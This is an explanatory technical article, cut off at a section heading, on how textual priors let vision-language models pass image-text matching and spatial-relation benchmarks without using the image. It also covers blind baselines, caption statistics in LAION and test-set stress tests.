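# Textual priors in image-text matching tests, and controlled image sets that remove them

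## Image-text matching tests and the relations that words suggest

Image-text matching is the task of scoring how well a caption fits an image. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, which are neural networks that take both pictures and text as input. In the usual test, a model receives one photograph and a few captions and has to pick the only true one. The wrong captions, called distractors, often differ from the true one by a word. A photograph of a mug standing on a table might come with "a mug on a table", "a mug under a table", "a mug to the left of a table" and "a mug to the right of a table". Researchers call a distractor this close to the true caption a hard negative, because checking which objects are in the photograph is not enough to reject it.

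The captions are not equally likely to begin with. Anyone who had to choose among the four mug captions without seeing the photograph would choose "on", and would usually be right. A model can do the same, and its score is then poor evidence of how it uses the image. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) addresses this problem with What'sUp, a set of photographs that show the same two objects in every relation tested, so that the usual relation is right no more often than any other.

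### How a model scores a caption

In most of these tests, the model scores each caption, and the highest-scoring caption counts as its answer. Different kinds of models compute this score differently.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, the best-known contrastive model, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns the image into a vector, a separate encoder does the same for the caption, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Each training batch contains N true pairs (32,768 for CLIP). Training compares all N × N combinations of image and caption, raising the similarity of the N true pairs and lowering that of the N² − N false ones. The encoders don't exchange information, so a single vector has to contain everything about the picture that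 matters for the caption.

Other models process the image and the caption together. BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) can produce a contrastive score, but it also has a matching head, a small classifier with two classes, "matched" and "unmatched". The classifier sits on top of a network in which 32 learned query vectors collect information from the image while the query vectors and the caption's words attend to one another. Each query vector yields its own matching score, and the caption's score is their average.

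A generative model writes text word by word. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used that ability for matching by computing the probability that the model would have written a particular caption for a particular image. For an image i and a caption t that consists of the words t₁ to tₘ (strictly, tokens, which may be parts of words), the score is a product:

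P(t | i) = P(t₁ | i) × P(t₂ | t₁, i) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, i)

Because the whole caption is given, the model can compute all the factors in parallel without generating anything.

Chat models often don't provide a score for each caption. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) put all the options into one multiple-choice prompt and took the reply as the answer. In the What'sUp experiments of 2023, researchers tested models that answer questions but have no matching score by asking "Is the mug on the table?", "Is the mug under the table?" and so on, one at a time, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The format matters when comparing published results, because a chat model given a multiple-choice prompt receives all the captions at once, while a contrastive model scores each one separately.

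### Textual priors, chance and blind baselines

A textual prior is how likely a caption or relation seems from the words alone. The default relation between two objects is the one they usually have, such as "on" for a mug and a table.

In a generative model one can see exactly where the prior enters. By Bayes' rule,

P(t | i) = P(i | t) × P(t) / P(i)

Here P(t) is the textual prior, and P(i | t) expresses how well the picture fits the words. When two captions compete for the same picture, P(i) cancels:

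P(on | i) / P(under | i) = [P(i | on) / P(i | under)] × [P(on) / P(under)]

Suppose the words alone make "on" nine times as likely as "under". The evidence from the picture must then favour "under" by more than nine to one for the model to choose it. A model that reads relations from images only weakly will choose "on" for every photograph, including those where "under" is correct. A contrastive model computes no word probabilities, but its scores may still include a caption offset, a part that is higher for some captions than for others regardless of the image.

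A prior does not always help. Lin and colleagues describe a picture with the true caption "people are posing in a kitchen" and the distractor "people are cooking in a kitchen". Text about people in a kitchen is slightly more likely to mention cooking than posing, so the prior favours the wrong caption. Whether a prior inflates or lowers a score depends on which captions the test's makers chose as distractors.

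Suppose a test has 100 photographs of mugs and tables, and the mug is on the table in 90 of them. A program that ignores the photographs and always answers "on" scores 90%. That is well above chance, the average score from random picking, which is 25% with four captions and 50% with two. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that a program uses the images. The right comparison is a blind baseline, the score of a model that receives the captions or questions but not the image, which is 90% here.

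A program that ignores the photographs and always chooses the default relation suggested by the words gets all 90 ordinary photographs right and all 10 unusual ones wrong. A model that uses the photographs and errs on one in ten has the same overall accuracy, so only the breakdown between ordinary and unusual photographs can distinguish the two. A score of 95% is not much more reassuring, since a model could reach it by following the same habit and getting five of the ten exceptions right. The default relation is a confound, a factor that varies together with the one being tested, so that nobody can tell which of them produced the result. In 90 of the 100 photographs, the words and the picture point to the same answer, so a right answer there is no evidence that the model used the picture.

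These proportions are realistic. In *SpatialSense*, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) counted the relations in Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs in which people had labelled the objects and how they relate. Of the relations that involve a table, 89.37% put something "on" it. Of all spatial relations in the collection, 66% are "on". They also trained a small network that received only the names of the two objects, and it picked the right relation from nine options 76.0% of the time. In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) used a broader set of Visual Genome relations, which also includes "wearing" and "has". Looking up the most frequent relation for a pair of object names gave the correct label 70% of the time, and the five most frequent relations included it 97% of the time.

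### Where the prior comes from

Part of the prior comes from how the world is arranged. People put mugs on tables, and when Kamath and colleagues searched Google Images in 2023 for a mug under a table, or to the left or right of one, they found no accurate pictures. This kind of prior is real knowledge and helps a model, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to measure vision separately. It is also stronger for some relations than for others, because many objects have a usual place above or below something, while few have a usual place to its left.

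A second part comes from what people write down, which is not a representative sample of what is true. The 2026 study by Kamath and colleagues repeats a standard example from language research, that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe" because everyone knows that people breathe. The textual prior can even favor what is less common in the world. Most bananas in shops are yellow, but "green banana" is the more likely phrase because people rarely mention the usual color.

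Yang and colleagues also trained their network that receives only object names on VRD, a different collection of labelled photographs. Tested on Visual Genome, it got 45.2% of the relations right, against 76.0% for the version trained on Visual Genome itself. The loss was smaller when the network was trained on Visual Genome and tested on VRD, where accuracy fell from 66.9% to 50.8%. Objects follow the same physical laws in both collections, so much of what the network learned must have come from how the photographs were chosen and labelled.

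Odd wording can also give distractors away. Many tests generate them with a program that replaces a word, swaps two words or shuffles the sentence. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects examples. One changes a true caption about olives and grapes on a plate so that they are "inside a plate", and another has the grass eating the horse. Some are ungrammatical, such as "Books the looking at people are". A model that rates only plausibility or grammar can reject these distractors without the picture, often well enough to beat models that do receive it.

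The remaining source of textual priors is skewed answers within a single test. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest figures, for VQA, a large set of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" without looking at the photograph gave 87% accuracy. The people who wrote the questions could see the photograph, so they tended to ask about things that were in it, such as a clock tower.

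Making each answer equally common across the test does not solve the problem, because a language model can still use the link between a question and its answer. Goyal and colleagues point out that questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while "Is the man standing" had "no" 69% of the time. The same can happen with captions. If a test has 50 photographs of mugs on tables and 50 of shoes under tables, "on" and "under" are equally common, but a program that goes by the object names scores 100%. The balance has to hold for each object pair (the two objects that a caption names), not just for the test as a whole.

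It is useful to distinguish awkwardly worded distractors from relations that the object names suggest, because the two problems need different fixes. Better-written distractors eliminate captions like "the olives inside the plate", but a model can still favor "the mug on the table" without using the image, because mugs are often on tables.

### Spatial words in LAION-2B

To answer from the picture, a model must have learned what "under" looks like. Kamath and colleagues therefore examined LAION-2B, the training data of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. LAION-2B contains roughly two billion images from the web with English captions, mostly the "alt text" that site owners attach to pictures.

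The researchers searched the captions for twelve spatial expressions, including "in front of", "behind", "above" and "to the left of". Together these occur in 0.64% of the captions, less often than the word "background" alone (0.84%). Many of the uses are not spatial ("under $25" is a price), and removing these left 0.22%. "Under" fell the most, from 0.27% to 0.0097%. "To the left of" and "to the right of" each occur in 0.0005%, or about ten thousand of the two billion captions.

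The captions that remain are often poor training examples. "Left" may mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture, and web captions follow no convention. "In front of" may mean nearer to the camera or on the side that an object faces. A ball under a desk looks little like a ball under water. One caption in the collection describes star trails above and below the celestial equator, which is not visible in the photograph. Another transcribes a joke about a bus coming "right behind you", printed over an image with no bus.

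Many relation words in captions can also be guessed from the nouns. If a caption mentions a house "above" the water, the two nouns already settle the relation, so a model can learn to expect the word without connecting it to anything in the image. The textual prior then comes from training rather than from the design of a test.

The researchers argue that contrastive training makes the problem worse. CLIP has to pick the right caption for an image out of about 32,000 in a batch. Several may be about dogs, so it helps to represent a Bernese mountain dog differently from other dogs. But a batch will almost never contain both "dog under table" and "dog on table" with everything else the same, so the model can match nearly every image to its caption while ignoring the preposition.

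One experiment supports the idea that rarity matters. On photographs that show one object behind another, two CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 52% when the captions used the rarer wording "behind" and 67% when they used the more frequent "in the background". Chance was 50%. However, the researchers found no other example like this.

Further training on four million LAION captions with spatial prepositions raised one CLIP model's score on What'sUp from 31.0% to just 33.1%, where chance is 25%. The small gain fits the complaint about the captions' quality. The researchers then added a copy of each caption with the preposition reversed, to force the model to tell the two apart. The model failed to fit this training data, with a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.01 in the same set-up without the reversed captions. It narrowed the choice down to the true caption and its reversed version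 but could not consistently pick the right one. The reversed captions should have solved the problem if undemanding batches were the whole cause, so something in the architecture or the form of supervision seems to be missing too.

### Reporting bias and the effect of scale

The 2026 paper by Kamath and colleagues attributes the lack of spatial relations in captions to reporting bias, the tendency of people to omit information they consider obvious or irrelevant. The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers cooperate by saying as much as the occasion needs and no more. Someone who captions a photograph of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters and raise the question of whose left is meant. When people do mention a relation, they usually put the smaller or more movable thing first, so captions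 describe a poster above a bed far more often than a bed under a poster. By the same reasoning, the researchers expected captions to lack exact counts, negations ("there are no parrots") and temporal relations such as "before" and "after".

They checked four bodies of text. These were LAION-2B, the captions that paid annotators wrote for the photograph collection COCO, and the training data of two openly documented generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. For each kind of information they searched for keywords, then read 100 of the hits by hand and scaled the count down by the share that was genuine. The results, as estimated percentages of the text examples:

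| Text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The spatial column counts four expressions, "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". The researchers dropped plain "on" because it nearly always appeared in phrases like "on sale". The LAION figure is rough. Before cleaning, the 2023 counts for practically the same four expressions add up to 0.29%, which agrees with the new study's 0.3%. After cleaning, they add up to only about 0.02%, compared with 0.1% in the new study. The two clean-ups evidently used different criteria, but useful spatial captions are very scarce by either figure.

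The researchers then tested models on each kind of information. The spatial test used What'sUp photographs with the relations on, under, left of and right of. The counting test had 507 images, with captions that gave every number from two to ten. The negation test had 800 cropped pictures, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [attribute]". The temporal test had 200 images and a choice between "before" and "after". Human annotators answered every item correctly.

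OpenCLIP models scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on the spatial test, where chance is 25%, and between 52% and 59% on the temporal test, where chance is 50%. On negation they scored 11.5% to 13.2%, well below the 25% expected by chance, because they in effect ignored the word "not" and chose an attribute that the object did have. They did best on counting, the most common of the four in LAION, with scores of 43.4% to 64.1% where chance is 11.1%. However, the counting images came from LAION, which may have inflated those scores.

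The researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models to find out whether scale helps. The models differed in size, in training set (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs) and in how many examples they saw during training (3 to 34 billion). Error fell steeply with more computation on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but did not fall on the spatial and temporal tests. It fell very slightly on negation, where it stayed around 87%, and more clearly on counting, though reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Translated captions from other languages improved only the negation score, and the spatial score dropped from 30.6% to 27.4%.

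The paper's title is slightly broader than this finding, because all 32 models are contrastive. Among generative models, size did matter for spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6% with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion. But size was clearly not the main factor, since two 7-billion-parameter versions of Molmo scored 75.5% and 87.6%, and Qwen2-VL, also with 7 billion, scored 98.3%. These models differ in architecture and training method as well as in data, and Qwen2-VL's developers have not disclosed all of its data, so the comparison cannot prove that better captions made the difference.

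In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on the cause, the researchers had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 captions contained spatial information, 2 a negation and 2 a temporal relation. When the instructions explicitly asked for all of these, the numbers rose to 14, 52 and 44. Asking for captions of at least 50 words, without specifying their content, produced more spatial language and more counting but no negations or temporal relations. People can evidently supply the missing information but leave it out when nobody asks for it. It is less certain that such captions would repair a model. The researchers could not afford to train one from scratch. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on data with 39% counting examples, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the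 same amount of ordinary data.

Closed models from 2024 already scored close to 100% on the spatial photographs, with 97.6% for OpenAI's o1 and 98.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Textual priors still affect models' answers, however. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that gave 14 models a blank image as a control. In every capable model, answers about horizontal relations depended on the picture, while answers about vertical relations came largely from priors. Both results can hold because a model can answer correctly on a clear photograph of two household objects and still use the default relation when the image is harder to read. These defaults are vertical, such as a mug being on a table or a lamp hanging from a ceiling.

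## Measuring what a model can score without the image

A test has no single blind baseline, because the score without the image depends on which program does the guessing. A program that only counts words extracts less information from the captions than one trained on a billion captions. Every blind score is therefore a lower limit on how well a model could score from the text alone. Researchers have tried several kinds of program, mostly on four caption tests from 2021 and 2022. ARO scrambles the word order of a true caption, or swaps its nouns or adjectives ("the table is on the plate"). CREPE replaces a word, swaps two words or adds a negation. VL-CheckList replaces an object, an attribute or a relation. VALSE changes one linguistic element, such as a number, a preposition or who does what to whom.

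### Length, plausibility and grammar

The simplest program is given only the number of words in each caption and picks the shortest. This works when the test's makers wrote the distractors by adding an object or an adjective to the true caption, which is then always shorter. It can't choose between "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table", which have the same number of words. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 tests in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* and list length as one of four biases. They attribute all four to the true captions and the distractors coming from different sources, often people in one case and a program in the other.

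A plausibility scorer rates how believable a sentence is. The usual one is Vera, a language model trained to judge commonsense statements. A grammar scorer estimates the probability that a sentence is well formed. Lin and colleagues compared the two on ARO. In one of its attribute items, the choices are "the wood floor and the black bag" and "the black floor and the wood bag". Both are grammatical, and on such items the grammar scorer reached only 58.4%, compared with 82.6% for Vera and 50% for chance. On items with scrambled word order, where chance is 20%, the grammar scorer reached 74.3% and Vera 59.8%. Each scorer mainly detects the kind of oddity it was trained to rate, so a test's makers need both. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) still uses Vera, along with a grammar model and the small language model GPT-2, to balance the captions of a new test.

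### The probability of the words

A general language model covers both kinds of oddity. It takes in a caption and returns its probability, by the same product as for a generative vision-language model but without the image. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log P(t) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The caption with the highest value counts as the answer. No term can be positive, so every additional word lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged, and the score mixes plausibility with length. Dividing by the number of words m gives the average per word. (Many studies report perplexity, which is e raised to minus this average, so that a low perplexity means a likely caption.)

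Scoring captions by the sum or the average of their words' log-probabilities can reverse the result. Suppose "a mug on a table" has a sum of −15 over five words, an average of −3. A distractor adds "with a spoon", three words that are easy to predict, at −2 each. Its sum is −21 and its average about −2.6, so the sum favours the shorter caption and the average favours the longer one. Udandarao and colleagues observed this with the language model LLaMA2-13B on SugarCrepe distractors that add an object to the true caption. The sum picked the true caption 92.0% of the time and the average only 16.3%, where chance is 50%. The low score does not make the test fair, because a program that always chose the caption with the lower average would score 83.7%.

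The language model can be small. In *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, about as many as a vision-language model's text encoder. It scored 95.3% on ARO's scrambled COCO captions, while GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 94.7%.

A general language model lacks experience with captions, which have their own patterns. Udandarao and colleagues therefore trained a small caption-writing model on web captions without the images. This text-only model scored 88.1% on the relation items of VL-CheckList. LLaMA2-13B scored 68.4% with the average and 70.9% with the sum, and CLIP, which received the images, scored 64.1%.

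### Noise in place of the photograph

All these programs measure the prior of some other model. To measure the prior of the vision-language model under test, researchers can give it an image without content. Lin and colleagues fed random noise to BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, matching the noise to the average brightness and spread of its training images. They then computed the probability of each caption as usual. In principle the prior is an average over many images,

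P(t) ≈ [P(t | i₁) + P(t | i₂) + … + P(t | iₙ)] / n

but one to three noise images gave as good an estimate as thousands of real photographs. (The same estimate can serve to correct a model's scores.) The method requires a model that assigns probabilities to words, so it doesn't apply directly to CLIP.

The table shows Lin and colleagues' results in percent. The last column is BLIP's caption probability with the real photograph.

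| Items | Chance | CLIP, with image | Vera, blind | OPT language model, blind | BLIP, noise | BLIP, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 62.0 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 95.3 |
| ARO, COCO word order | 20.0 | 46.0 | 59.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| CREPE, replaced word | 16.7 | 22.3 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 55.4 | 73.2 |
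| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7 | 26.6 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7 | 28.8 | 66.2 | 5.0 | 60.8 | 79.6 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50.0 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 59.3 | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50.0 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 58.7 | 78.7 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50.0 | 63.1 | 85.7 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 90.8 |

In every row, at least one blind program beats CLIP. On the word-order items, BLIP scored 98.6% with noise in place of the photographs, more than twice CLIP's 46.0%, and the real photographs added less than a point. On ARO's relation items, the photographs added 1.5 points. Compared only with chance, BLIP's 89.1% on those items would look like a good grasp of relations.

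No single blind model scores highest on every test. On VL-CheckList's relation items, Vera scored nearly ten points higher than BLIP given noise in place of the image, and 26 points higher than OPT. On CREPE's negation items, OPT scored 5.0%, far below chance, while Vera scored 66.2%. Test designers who tried only OPT might have concluded that the wording of the negation items doesn't reveal the correct answer.

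Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent these problems in the spatial items of *VALSE*, the fourth test. They removed the preposition from a COCO caption and had a language model propose replacements that fitted the sentence. They discarded ungrammatical results, kept each preposition about equally common in true captions and distractors, and had three people check each item against its picture. GPT-1, a text-only model from 2018, still picked the true caption in 77.2% of the 535 items, 27 points above chance. The best of the five models that received the images scored 67.7%, and CLIP scored 64.3%.

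The balancing failed because it was done across the whole test, not for each combination of objects. In one item, a cat plays with a pocket knife "on" or "underneath" a table, and one of these prepositions is more likely with those nouns. When Udandarao and colleagues trained their blind captioner further on COCO captions, the source of these items, its score on them rose from 75.1% to 83.1%. GPT-1 scores 53.1% on VALSE's singular and plural items and 51.2% on its balanced counting items, so neither set shows this weakness. A single blind baseline averaged over the whole test would have hidden these differences.

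### Blind tests of chat models

The models given images in these comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, so the figures do not show how well newer models use images. Researchers still use the blind test. For a chat model, they usually leave the image out or send a uniform gray one, and both methods can give misleading results.

A model given a blank gray image can describe that image instead of guessing from the question's words. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked six models how many objects of some kind were in a blank picture. They answered "0" to between 32% and 99% of the questions, which accurately describes a blank picture but is almost never the right answer in the test. Their blind scores of 1% to 22% therefore don't show which number the words suggest.

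A model's score without the image depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six well-known tests without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, and often described details of pictures they had never received. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories of question. Test makers often use this "guess" prompt to find questions that need no image, so they may miss some. It is unclear why accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that a model draws on more patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if it had an image, but they did not examine the model's internal workings.

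The 70% to 80% figure is a ratio that doesn't account for chance, so it sounds worse than it is. One of the six tests consists of yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%, or 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that normally scores 80%. Raw scores are easier to interpret. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about images, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly (48%) without the images, compared with 76.0% with them.

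How well a model can score from the text alone varies greatly among recent tests. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given only the text of 12 other tests of spatial understanding, scored from 2 points below random guessing to 42 points above it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas. *Lost on Campus* (2026) reports its results carefully, giving a current model's text-only score beside chance and the majority-class baseline (the score from always giving the most common answer). The text-only score was close to both, and adding the images raised it substantially.

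### Training on the test itself

A blind chat model uses only what it already knows. But a test can also contain regularities that nobody would know beforehand and that a model could pick up from similar questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) present the Test-set Stress-Test, which measures them. The procedure works on questions as well as captions:

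1. Remove the images, keep the questions, answer options and correct answers, and divide them at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model (the researchers used Qwen2-7B) on four of the folds.
3. Give the model the questions of the fifth fold without the answers, and record the probability it assigns to the correct option of each. This is the question's bias score. For questions that require a number, the bias score is how close the model's answer comes.
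4. Repeat this until every fold has been the fifth one. The average of all the bias scores is the held-out score of the test.

The model never trains on a question before answering it, so a high held-out score cannot come from memorizing that question. The model may instead have known the answer from its original training, as with "How tall is the refrigerator?", or learned a pattern from the other four folds. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues subtract the same model's score before fine-tuning, which leaves the part of the score that is learnable from the test.

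Some questions in CV-Bench ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. When one of the objects is a set of books, the books are the right answer in 60 of 64 questions. A bookcase is an option in 42 questions and is never the right answer. A model that has seen a few dozen of these answers can do well on the rest without any sense of depth.

The researchers applied the procedure to several tests. VSI-Bench has questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, and like CV-Bench's, they are generated from templates. MMMU, from which MMMU-Pro derives, has college-level questions written without templates. MMStar contains questions selected because they need the image. The last column shows the share of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered correctly without images. It uses a different scoring rule, so it is only roughly comparable with the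 other columns. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Test | Qwen2-7B before training | Held-out score | Difference | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

GPT-4o could answer more than half of the MMMU questions without the images, but training on those questions barely improved Qwen2-7B's blind score. MMMU's weakness is that a model can answer many questions using knowledge gained elsewhere. With VSI-Bench, a model can instead learn to answer blind by training on the benchmark's own questions. A blind test without that training would have missed this problem, because Qwen2-7B initially scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench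 questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

Even if a model never sees the answers to a test, it may well see questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about different rooms, and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7). Someone who saw only the scores with the videos would probably have reported a large advance in spatial understanding.

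Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on about 573,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

The Test-set Stress-Test has weaknesses. Random folds may put one question about a room in the training part and another about the same room in the test part. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the difference on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The result for CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when the researchers repeated the procedure. A small difference, as on MMMU, is only a lower limit, since a stronger text model might produce a larger one. Designers can use the bias scores to decide which questions to rewrite or remove.

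### What a blind score says about a sighted model

A high blind score proves that a program can pass the test without the image, but a model that scores well when given the image may still have used it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this inference on a similar problem in text, and gave the result in their title, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In NLI, or natural language inference, a model decides whether a first sentence implies a second one, contradicts it or leaves it open. A model that received only the second sentence got 70% of the answers right, because annotators had left clues in the wording, while a model that received both got 91%. The researchers then picked examples that a model had solved from such clues and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. For example, a second sentence about a girl riding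 her ox in a desert was false when the first sentence placed her in a green field, and true once they moved her to the Sahara. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would have kept its old answer.

The full model changed its answer correctly in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% of cases for the change from "left open" to "implied". So the model had learned to use the first sentence even though its training data rewarded ignoring it. The clues still determined its answer in a substantial minority of cases.

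Wu and colleagues devised a check for image tests that requires no new material. From ARO's attribute items, they selected the roughly 15% for which three language models, on average, scored the wrong caption higher. On these hard items, following the textual prior leads to the wrong answer. The linguistic gap, as they call it, is a model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on the hard items. It should be large for a model that follows the prior and near zero for one that doesn't.

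| Model | All items | Hard items | Linguistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4 | 57.9 | 3.4 |
| CLIP, further trained on COCO | 63.2 | 60.4 | 2.7 |
| NegCLIP | 74.9 | 61.7 | 13.2 |
| BLIP, matching head | 88.6 | 88.1 | 0.5 |

The language models scored 84.5% on these items without the images, and BLIP's matching head scored 88.6% with them. Despite the similar scores, BLIP must have used the images, because it did just as well where the textual prior misleads. Inferring from the high blind score that a model relied on the prior would have been wrong for BLIP and CLIP, but largely right for NegCLIP.

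Only items where the more plausible caption doesn't match the photograph can show whether BLIP reads the relation from the image. These are a small share of ARO, so the difference between BLIP's scores with noise and with photographs cannot settle the question. In a set of photographs that showed the unusual relation as often as the usual one, half the items would be of this kind.

A blind score at chance rules out clues in the captions alone, but not clues in the photographs or in the way photographs and captions go together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed the same limit in language inference in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). They built a deliberately broken version of a language inference test, with one code word in the first sentence and another in the second, so that only the two together revealed the answer. A model that receives only one of the sentences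 can do no better than chance on this test, and a model that receives both can get everything right without understanding either. They found a milder case in the real test. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding a single noun from the first sentence, such as "camera", raised this to 74.6%, which means that the model solved 15% of the items previously considered hard.

### Blind controls for fine-tuning on hard negatives

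NegCLIP's large gap matters because its training method is a popular way to try to make models sensitive to word order and to which attribute belongs to which object. Its developers trained CLIP further on COCO captions, adding for each true caption a hard negative, which is a copy with two words or phrases swapped. In Wu and colleagues' reproduction, this method raised accuracy on ARO's attribute items by almost 12 points over ordinary training on COCO, but by only about one point on the hard ones, since the swapped captions had mainly taught the model which captions sound wrong.

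*CompoSET* (2026) also supports this. Its wrong options are changed images, so knowing which captions sound odd doesn't help. NegCLIP scored 7.0% and a CLIP model without hard negatives scored 7.8%, so NegCLIP no longer had the advantage it showed on ARO. The two models also differ in original training data and in how finely they divide the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

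Chodavarapu's study of November 2026 examines the remedy in models that answer questions. He built CompHall, a set of 2,860 questions about spatial relations, attributes, counts, and parts and wholes. Each has three options, two of them hard negatives. He trained three models on about 2,000 of the questions and tested them on 423 others, once with the photograph and once with a gray image. Chance is 33.3%, and the results after training are averages over three runs:

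| Model | With image, before → after | Gray image, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5 → 51.1 | 39.2 → 44.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0 → 59.8 | 39.0 → 42.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2 → 52.6 | 45.9 → 48.8 |

After training, LLaVA-1.5's score rose twice as much without the photograph as with it. Before training, the model scored 8.8 points higher on spatial questions with the real photographs than with a gray image. Afterwards, it scored 47.3% with the photographs and 48.0% with the gray image. The gray-image control shows that the model's rise from 41.2% to 47.3% with the photographs came from the words. Without that control, the rise would have looked like better vision.

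LLaVA-NeXT's spatial score rose by 14.6 points with the photograph and by 8.6 without it, so more than half of the gain was possible from the words alone. The photograph's contribution also grew, from 9.5 to 15.5 points. Idefics2's score with the photograph hardly changed.

The questions about parts and wholes did not test vision. A typical question is whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man. On 500 additional questions of this type, six models scored between 66% and 95% when a gray image replaced the photograph. With one of two prompt wordings, all six scored higher with the gray image than with the photograph.

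Since CompHall's training and test questions come from the same templates, Chodavarapu also tested the models on the spatial-relation questions of CV-Bench. These have two options, so he asked each question in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. After training on CompHall, LLaVA-NeXT rose from 62.8% to 85.9%, Idefics2 from 63.8% to 69.8%, and LLaVA-1.5 from 57.6% to 60.8%. Without the image, the two LLaVA models still scored close to the 50% expected by chance, so their gains depended on the image. Training LLaVA-NeXT only on the non-spatial questions raised its score to 66.1%, so practice with multiple-choice questions was not the main cause. Training it only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" still raised its score on "above" and "below" from 65.4% to 78.8%.

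The same fine-tuning taught one model about spatial relations and another mostly the question writer's habits, and the difference could not be seen from their ordinary scores. The hard negatives may have contributed little. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5 on the correct answers alone, without contrasting them with the wrong ones, it scored 51.3%, against 51.5% for the full method. He ran this comparison only once, on a model that had improved little, so we don't know whether the contrast helped LLaVA-NeXT.

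## Rewriting and filtering captions to remove the clues

When a test's captions reveal the answers, its makers can keep the photographs and change the text. They can write better distractors or delete the items that a program answers correctly without the image, and SugarCrepe, the best-known attempt, did both.

### The three stages of SugarCrepe

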